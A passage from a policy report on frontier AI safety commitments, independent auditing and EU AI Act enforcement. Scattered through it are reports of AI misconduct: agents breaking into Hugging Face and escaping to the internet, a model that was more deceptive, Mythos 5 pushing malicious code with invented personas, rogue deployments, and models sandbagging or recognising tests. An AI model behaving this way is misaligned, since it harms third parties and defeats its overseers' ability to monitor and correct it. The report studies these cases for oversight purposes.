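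xAI's conduct is harder to defend. At the Seoul summit it had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It produced a draft that month, which Gallagher says consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August.

The August version contained an unusually clear rule that xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher counters that loss of control may be a greater danger in a model that carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do.

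A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent and passed. The limit may have pushed xAI to make its models somewhat more honest, or the company may have aimed for a passing score. In either case, a rule that allows a model to lie in 49 per cent of tests is not very demanding.

| Case | What the company had promised | What it did | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause | To stop if its safeguards were not ready | Removed the promise before it had to pause | Rewriting |
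| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Said the rule also required long-range autonomy | Narrow reading |
| Google's Deep Think | New evaluations after a material improvement | First cited old evaluations, then mentioned new ones | Unclear |
| xAI's framework | To publish by February 2025 | Published a draft, then a full version six months late | Breach |
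| xAI's honesty limit | No release above 50 per cent | Released a coding model at 71.9 per cent | Breach, unless the limit excluded coding models |

A law that only penalized companies for breaking their own rules might penalize xAI. It would lead to a long dispute with OpenAI, and it would not penalize Anthropic. For this reason, Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important of the four, though not the worst.

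### Companies that held back

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 suggests the opposite. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring needed roughly 20 units of computing power for every 100 used to run the models it covers.

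OpenAI said it was slowing down because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The second reason comes from OpenAI's promise in its Preparedness Framework about how it would handle Critical models. That promise had already led the company to pause some of its work on Astra on 7 August.

The wider pause in August looks more like a reaction to events. The framework calls for a halt at the Critical level, but OpenAI also stopped work because of a break-in that had publicly embarrassed it. A second break-in would have been much more damaging, so OpenAI had a selfish reason to stop regardless of its commitments.

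Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because it believed its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one. Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's new policy had replaced its promise to pause with a requirement for such reports, and the company used this one to argue against pausing. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations.

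OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run reached a chatbot on the internet. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face break-in were not enough. This time OpenAI identified a specific assumption that had failed, saying "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet*, 2026).

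Safety cases were only a proposal then, so OpenAI was not obeying a published rule. Writing down the assumption probably helped anyway, because once it proved false, anyone at the company who wanted to continue had to explain why training was still safe.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people authorised.

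This decision is the closest of the three to a kept promise. In August OpenAI said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and in September it gave up a planned product that did not meet its standards. But outsiders cannot see exactly what those standards were, or whether customers would have wanted the model. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

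Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of this kind of policy. OpenAI did pause on its own, but its pauses lasted weeks, and the longer ones followed security failures, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year because a test result had crossed a threshold.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot could not have relied on filters instead, because it let the public download the model in November, and people who run their own copy can remove filters.

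Moonshot's decision shows that a company will give up some performance for safety, even when it has strong competitors. The sacrifice was modest, however, because the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent. A determined user could also train a downloaded copy on the missing material.

Companies have accepted extra computing costs, annoyed customers, lower scores and delays of several weeks. In these cases, no company gave up its place among the leading developers, the loss Anthropic feared when it dropped its promise.

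### Could companies promise together?

A joint commitment could remove much of this fear. In the example of the two companies, each releases because it cannot rely on the other to wait. Under a binding agreement, neither could win business by releasing alone. They would either pause together and lose nothing or release together and lose $4 billion each, so both would choose to pause.

Each company would still need to know that the other was keeping the agreement, and the agreement would have to include any company close behind them. Anthropic's new policy illustrates the first difficulty. Under the policy, the company will match its competitors' safeguards before proceeding if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. If every company adopted this clause, each could wait for the others to go first, and none would have to act. An agreement with a common starting date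 and outside inspectors would avoid this problem.

Company leaders have shown some interest in acting together. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Axios reports that the frontier companies also signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

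The next step is risky under American competition law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products can look very much like an agreement to restrict supply, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

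On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to show an agreement existed, because a company may lawfully decide by itself to slow down, even if its rivals do the same. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed talks that a joint pause would require.

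Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, who could tell companies what they may discuss without giving them general permission to limit competition.

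Companies would probably find it easier to defend an agreement on common tests or auditors than one on release dates, because common tests or auditors would still let them compete to release first. Companies signed the Joint Commitment eleven days after the subscribers sued. Its outside auditors may help rivals trust one another's safety work, but a company that pauses still risks losing business to one that doesn't.

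## How outsiders can verify a company's safety claims

Verification means establishing whether a company's safety claim is true, using evidence the company does not fully control. A regulator needs such evidence when a company reports that it has followed its own rules. Similarly, companies could pause together only if each had good evidence that the others had stopped. Verification is difficult in AI because companies hold most of the evidence themselves.

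### Checking one claim from start to finish

An outsider can't check the claim "every model was evaluated before staff used it" as worded, because the company could decide afterwards what its key terms meant. "Every model" might leave out small models, or new versions of old ones. "Evaluated" might mean a month of tests or one quick run. "Staff" might not include the researchers who trained the model.

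The auditor and the company need to agree on a safety claim that could be proven false, such as "Between January and June, nobody outside the testing team had access to a new version of any model until that version had completed every test in our safety framework." They also need to define what counts as a new version, because a company can give a model new tools or loosen its filters without retraining it, and either change can make the model more dangerous.

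The auditor then decides what evidence would refute the claim. One version that staff used before its tests ended would be enough. To look for one, the auditor needs a list of all versions, the test logs, and records of who had access to each version and when.

The list of models is the least reliable of these, because a company might forget a model or hide one. An auditor can look for missing models by examining how the company used its computer chips. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so heavy chip use that the listed models don't explain would be suspicious. This method, called compute accounting, is technically hard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect that less thorough audits will have to rely on the company's own account of how it used its chips.

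The next step is the inspection. Suppose the company has 200 versions and staff used ten of them too early. A random sample of 20 would miss all ten about one time in three, and a sample of 50 would miss them about one time in 20. A computer can compare dates quickly, so the auditor might as well check all 200 and use the time saved to repeat some of the tests. Repeating them would show whether the company ran the tests as it described and whether it reported the bad results along with the good ones. Interviews may also reveal informal early access that left no record.

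The auditor can read sensitive material at the company's offices or on a laptop the company monitors, much as advisers examine confidential records before a merger, and publish only a summary. In it, the auditor might report that it compared dates for all 200 versions, found ten that staff had used early, and could not confirm that the list was complete. An auditor without a regulator's legal powers can't force a company to hand over a record, but Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count an unjustified refusal against the company, as they can in finance.

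An audit finding starts to go out of date when the company produces the next version of its AI system. Auditors could therefore examine slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year, with an extra review after a major release or serious incident. Software could monitor faster changes. Any certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold.

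### What each kind of access can settle

The access an outsider needs depends on the claim they are checking. An auditor with unlimited use of a public chatbot could learn a lot about how it answers dangerous questions, but nothing about when the company tested it.

| Access | Claims it can help settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the released product refuses particular requests | What the model could do if someone got past its safeguards |
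| Model without safeguards | How dangerous the model's abilities are | How well the safeguards work in the real product |
| Internal records | Whether tests took place, what they found and who approved a release | Events that nobody recorded, and records the company withheld |
| Interviews | How people make decisions in practice | Whether their memories are accurate and complete |
| Code and weights | How safeguards work, and whether a model has abilities that ordinary tests miss | Whether the company has other models, and why managers took a decision |

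An auditor who assesses one system correctly can still reach a wrong conclusion about the company. The public product may have strong controls while staff use a more capable version with wider permissions. A company may also protect customers' accounts well but store its model weights carelessly, and a thief who took the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and management.

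Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, thinks outsiders should examine training as well. A model might develop a tendency to deceive partway through training and then learn to hide it before the final version, which outsiders usually test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes three levels of access that Apollo proposes: unfinished versions of the model, the data used in training, and a record of how the developer responded to warning signs.

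Apollo has tried the first of these on versions from an OpenAI training run that included no safety training. After Apollo trained them further, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87 per cent of the time in one scenario about breaking a promise, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. The result shows that such tendencies can change greatly during training, but not that they would stop being visible before release.

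### The four AI Assurance Levels

"Independently audited" could mean three weeks of testing a chatbot or several years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell the difference. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion it could justify | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
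| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of one system and some internal information | "We found no evidence in three weeks that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks" | Abilities that only skilled testing brings out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with test logs, decision records, interviews and models without safeguards | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rule" | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
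| AAL-3, high | Several years, with weights, training data, all relevant staff and continuous monitoring | "The company had no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | "The company kept to the agreed restriction, even if it tried to evade it" | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

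The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts the company. For the claim about staff use, an AAL-1 auditor would largely accept the company's account of its procedure. An AAL-2 auditor would compare a sample of the logs, which could expose carelessness but probably not well-planned fraud. An AAL-3 auditor would see models as the company trained them and could look for any that were missing from the list. An AAL-4 auditor would also check that nobody had tampered with the chips or the logs.

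A high level does not mean that a company is safe. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that its safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They gave early and late 2027 as possible dates for the top two levels, but only if large investments began soon. An international agreement to limit AI would probably need AAL-4, because each government would have to assume the other might cheat.

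### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An auditor's judgement is less credible if the company can reward a favourable one. Contracts can forbid tying fees to findings, but an auditor may still hope that a lenient report will bring more work. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. Staying below those thresholds would be hard in frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm that earned all its fees from six developers in equal shares would get about 17 per cent from each.

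A company that chooses its own auditor can get a favourable report despite poor safeguards, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a one in five chance of wrongly passing such a company, and their mistakes are independent. If the company could try them one after another in private and publish only a favourable report, it would have a 67 per cent chance of getting one.

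Insurers could pay the auditors instead, or companies could contribute to a common fund managed by a regulator or industry body. Insurers have reason to want accurate findings because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they lose no more than the policy limit, so they may care less about the largest disasters. Brundage has also suggested a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditor. There is little evidence yet on which arrangement works best.

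AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. Rules for individual auditors are harder to set, because many of the best-qualified people own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. Other team members would have to disclose their shares, and people who had recently left the company could still do narrow technical jobs.

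A company can also limit what even a completely independent auditor learns by setting the scope of the audit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 records of their work. But METR and OpenAI had agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose during training.

Publication rights matter because a finding that stays private does not help customers or the public. METR (2026) set a good example when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered the dangers of models automating research. It published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it explained the differences. Readers could see how METR's assessment had changed during its dealings with the company.

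### METR's pilot with four companies

METR ran the most ambitious test of these arrangements so far with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that the companies used internally, which the public could not have tested. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the unedited reasoning text generated during tasks. The companies also provided confidential information about how they used and monitored AI.

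METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which required METR to submit reports for approval.

The companies still had considerable control. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The companies could also remove or anonymise any of their confidential information, and METR flagged this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it had left out nothing important to those conclusions.

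METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with companies, which also affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant. METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

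The pilot nevertheless produced findings unfavourable to the companies. METR found that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these very hard to stop, but it expected the danger to grow substantially within months. In May, agents at OpenAI began to leave one another messages and found an unauthorised route to the internet. This was not necessarily a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but it suggests that METR was assessing the right kind of risk.

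The pilot falls between the first two assurance levels. METR examined practices across each company, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but it had only a month and relied heavily on what the companies told it. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

Outside reviewers can also change what a company does. In October 2026 METR reported that a review had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has widened its coverage.

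Anthropic plans to give outsiders more lasting access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor measures such as how much AI research AI itself performs. Using several organisations should make it harder for the company to rely on one friendly evaluator. How well this works will depend largely on whether Anthropic can end the arrangement after a critical report.

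### Testing without revealing the questions

When an outsider tests a company's model, the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret and the company wants to keep the model's weights secret. If the evaluator sends questions through the company's ordinary interface, the company can see them and could train its next model on the answers. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the company would have to hand over the weights. According to MINT Research, the people who ran a recent trial knew of no case in which a frontier developer had given an outside evaluator unencrypted weights to keep test questions secret.

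The trial that AVERI and Google announced in August 2026 offers a way round the problem. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. Google supplied the encrypted weights. AVERI supplied encrypted questions from an unused set belonging to MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI safety tests.

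Both sides first approved the code that would run, and the hardware produced a signed record of which code was running. Neither side wanted to reveal all of its code, so they divided it into small pieces and allowed the hidden pieces to use only approved functions that could not connect to a network. An evaluator could therefore be confident that the hidden code could not send the questions to Google. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

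MINT Research also reports where the trial fell short. Google could not convert all of its code to the approved form in time, so AVERI had to accept some parts that nobody outside Google had inspected. Google's own services also signed and checked the record of which code was running. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, though less than in an ordinary test.

The protection added less than 5 per cent to the computing required, by the trial's estimate. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and reviewing code, which should get cheaper if companies reuse the same arrangements. The method has not yet handled a model that needs many chips at once, as the most capable models do.

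AVERI and Google published no safety score, so the trial gave the public evidence about the method but not about how safe the model was. To rely on a published score, the public would also need proof that customers were using the same model that was tested. Still, the trial weakens the argument that companies can't allow independent tests without exposing their models' weights.

### Government testing and models that suspect a test

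Government institutes test models only when companies agree, but they can get access that few others have. Companies let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so it can measure a model's full ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has far fewer resources, but its work can still be useful in a dispute, such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy.

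AISI's tests in July 2026 showed both the value and the danger of this access. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models, with the filters off and the internet on, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are only a rough guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

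In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm. It accepted part of the blame because it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and because some of its instructions wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution. It now plans to justify internet access for each test and to monitor tests as they run. AISI also asked METR to review the incident, a sensible precaution because evaluators can make mistakes.

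If Mythos 5 believed during the incident that its victims were imaginary, its behaviour might reveal little about how it would treat real people. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described how AISI had investigated this. AISI built simulated copies of the exercise, ran models in them, and studied the models' reasoning. It also asked the models directly whether an attack would affect real people.

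Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

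Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because an unsafe model may recognise the test and behave well. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model never attacks. If an unsafe model attacks in 80 per cent of tests, one test without an attack raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 83 per cent. If an unsafe model attacks in only 10 per cent of tests because it usually recognises them, the same result raises the chance to just 53 per cent.

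Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these exercises, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether models are improving.

Auditors can reduce the risk that a model behaves differently under test by making tests more realistic, comparing them with records of ordinary use, and examining the model's internal workings for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, but they can't yet rule it out. A company that claims a model is safe because it passed its tests should therefore provide evidence that the model would behave the same way elsewhere, or that other safeguards would contain it if it didn't. AISI (2026) takes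 the second approach in its own work, requiring test environments to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Can companies agree on a number?

Even an auditor with full access needs something definite to check. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). An auditor could not enforce such limits without a way to measure intelligence. Eight days before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a measure.

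Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a word. Researchers test it using the probability *p* it gave to each fragment that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were guessing between two equally likely options.

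OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. That loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

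Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

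Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but thinks using it as a limit has serious drawbacks. The companies test their models on different private code, so their loss figures are not comparable. A company with more predictable code would get a lower loss from an equally capable model.

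Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. A company normally wants its model to look as capable as possible, but under a limit it would gain by making the model look worse. It might, for example, leave some kinds of code out of pretraining and teach them later. An auditor would have to look for deliberate underperformance as well as for test questions in the training data.

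Several changes would make the proposal easier to verify. An outside body could keep a secret set of text and measure the loss of each company's model on it in a secure enclave. It could then test the same model again after reinforcement learning, and use compute accounting to look for models the company had not submitted. The companies would also need to attach a number to the monitoring milestone, such as the share of staged escapes their monitors catch. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's reply raises the idea of evaluators working inside companies.

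Pachocki's proposal is still useful because it is specific enough for Kaplan to criticise with data. If a company promised never to train a model with a loss below 0.70 on an agreed text, an auditor could show that it had broken the promise by finding one with a loss of 0.69. A promise to develop superintelligence carefully gives an auditor no such number to check.

### Cost, scarce experts and weak standards

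Frontier developers can afford audits. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the level above which Illinois will require audits from 2028, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue. But a small company might abandon a product because it couldn't pay for an audit. A cheaper audit is reasonable if a mistake would do little damage.

Finding enough auditors may be harder than paying them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialist organisations that assess the safety of frontier AI. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while METR has 21 to 50 employees and Apollo has 15 to 20. Kahn (2026) points out in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AI companies often hire qualified people away with lucrative offers.

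Brundage told Kahn that mixed teams could help. An accounting firm might supply people to examine records, a security firm could test whether attackers could break in, and a safety nonprofit could study the model. Such teams should work fairly well for checking dates, access rights and approvals, which many industries already check. They will help less with judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, because even specialists don't yet have reliable methods for this.

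Rapid growth could also lead to the hurried, poor-quality audits that Brundage worries about. Starting gradually with AAL-1 audits would give new firms time to learn, but regulators would have to keep the lowest level from becoming permanent.

Weak standards are a greater danger, because even a competent and honest auditor can produce a misleading result by applying them. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before releasing a system. An auditor could easily confirm this, and customers might then trust the company more than they should. Companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague, which is one reason outsiders have tested models more than they have checked specific claims.

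Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply an outside standard too. But the field has not yet agreed on detailed criteria, so two good auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. Until it does, auditors should at least state the standard they used beside their conclusion, so that readers can judge how demanding the test was.

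## How the European Commission assesses companies that signed its code

An auditor or testing institute sees only what a company agrees to show, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand more. Through its AI Office, the Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, a binding law that covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Most developers of the most advanced models have chosen to show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

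### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties under the Act, such as having a copyright policy. Companies have further duties if their models carry "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to seriously harm health, safety or society on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, lists these further duties. The companies must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

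These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor.

The duties are too general to follow as instructions. Article 55, for example, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but does not define "adequate". Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and it came out on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

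### What a signature is worth

The main legal benefit of signing is a simpler way to prove compliance. Under Article 55, a company "may rely on codes of practice" to show that it meets its systemic-risk duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A company that doesn't follow a code or a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

A harmonised standard would give companies stronger protection than the code does, because the law presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the duties it covers. Article 55 contains no such presumption for the code, so a signatory can follow the code and still face an investigation.

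The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they should reduce or increase it. A signatory that made an honest effort could reasonably hope for a smaller fine, but the Commission might impose a larger one on a company that ignored its written commitments.

The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act or failing to meet the Commission's demands under it. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, so to fine a signatory for a broken promise, the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached a legal duty.

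The Commission also offers signatories some advantages as a matter of policy. In its *General FAQ*, it promises to focus on whether signatories follow the code. It expects other companies to explain how their own measures meet the law, perhaps by comparing them with the code point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It also promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments just because they needed time to implement them all.

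A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, but it would still have duties under the Act and would have to show the Commission that it had another way of meeting them. In this respect the code differs from a company's own safety framework. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, nothing in its policy obliged it to find another way to achieve the same result.

### Who signed and who refused

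In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. According to the trade publication TechInformed, xAI criticised the rest of the code for "overreach".

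Meta refused to sign any part of the code. TechInformed reports that Meta called it too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are also missing from the list of signatories. The Act still applies to these companies if they provide their models in the EU.

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight of them were no longer on the list and one new name, AI Studio Delta, had been added. None of the eight is a frontier developer, so the change probably matters little for the most dangerous models.

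A company's signature is weak evidence of good practice. The Future of Life Institute could not find a meaningful safety team at xAI almost a year after the company signed the code's safety chapter.

### What signatories must do and send to the AI Office

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes each measure in the safety and security chapter. A signatory first writes a framework much like those many companies already publish. In it, the signatory must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and estimate when its models will pass the highest level reached so far.

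Before releasing a model, the company identifies ways the model could cause large-scale harm, tests for them, and estimates how likely and how severe they are. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do and users can get round safeguards. It may continue developing the model or release it only if it finds the risk acceptable. The company makes this decision itself, as under the Seoul commitments, but must now give its reasoning to a public authority.

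The chapter also strengthens outside testing. Signatories must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings, and can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These requirements go beyond what any company had volunteered in the frameworks that SaferAI studied.

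| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| Notice that a company is developing one of the most advanced models | Once the company knows it is |
| The complete framework, with nothing blacked out | Within five business days of the company confirming it, and again after each update |
| A report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards | Before release, with updates as the risks change |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within two days if critical infrastructure is affected; other deadlines depend on severity |

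A signatory must also check at least once a year whether it has followed its own framework, and explain any failure. It keeps its safety records for at least ten years.

The public sees much less than the AI Office because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where needed to reduce risk. Mistral, for example, could have sent the AI Office a full framework without publishing one, and the scorecards would still list the framework as missing.

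### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office usually begins with a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff question a company about its practices and suggest improvements. The Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and says it may use its formal powers if a dialogue is not enough. The Act allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue before each of the first three steps below, but does not require one.

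| Formal step | When the Commission can take it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | Request changes, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
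| Fine (Article 101) | When a company has broken the Act or failed to meet a demand, deliberately or through negligence | Impose a penalty based on worldwide turnover |

A request for information must state its purpose and warn the company that it can be fined for a false or incomplete answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Lawyers can reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they say.

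The Commission's power to evaluate a model gives it the access that private auditors most often lack. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access to source code. The more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every kind of access that the company's own employees have.

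The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This would help keep test questions secret, as the secure enclave did in AVERI and Google's trial.

The Commission may have difficulty finding suitable evaluators. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it narrows an already small pool of experts.

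### Required measures and binding commitments

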